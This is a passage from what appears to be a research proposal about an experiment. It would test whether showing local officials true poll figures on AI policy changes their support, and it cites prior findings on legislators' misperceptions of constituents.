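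After collecting the officials' guesses, the researcher could show the true figure to a random half of them and then ask everyone whether they support the policy. Earlier evidence is mixed on whether seeing the figure would change their support. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll of constituents, or a few dozen phone calls, changed how legislators voted. But Adam Thal told the Niskanen Center that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial struggles, and that correcting them does little to change the politicians' opinions. A poll on AI is more like the field experiments, because it measures what voters want rather than how they live. With 500 local officials, the experiment could detect a change in support of about 9 points.
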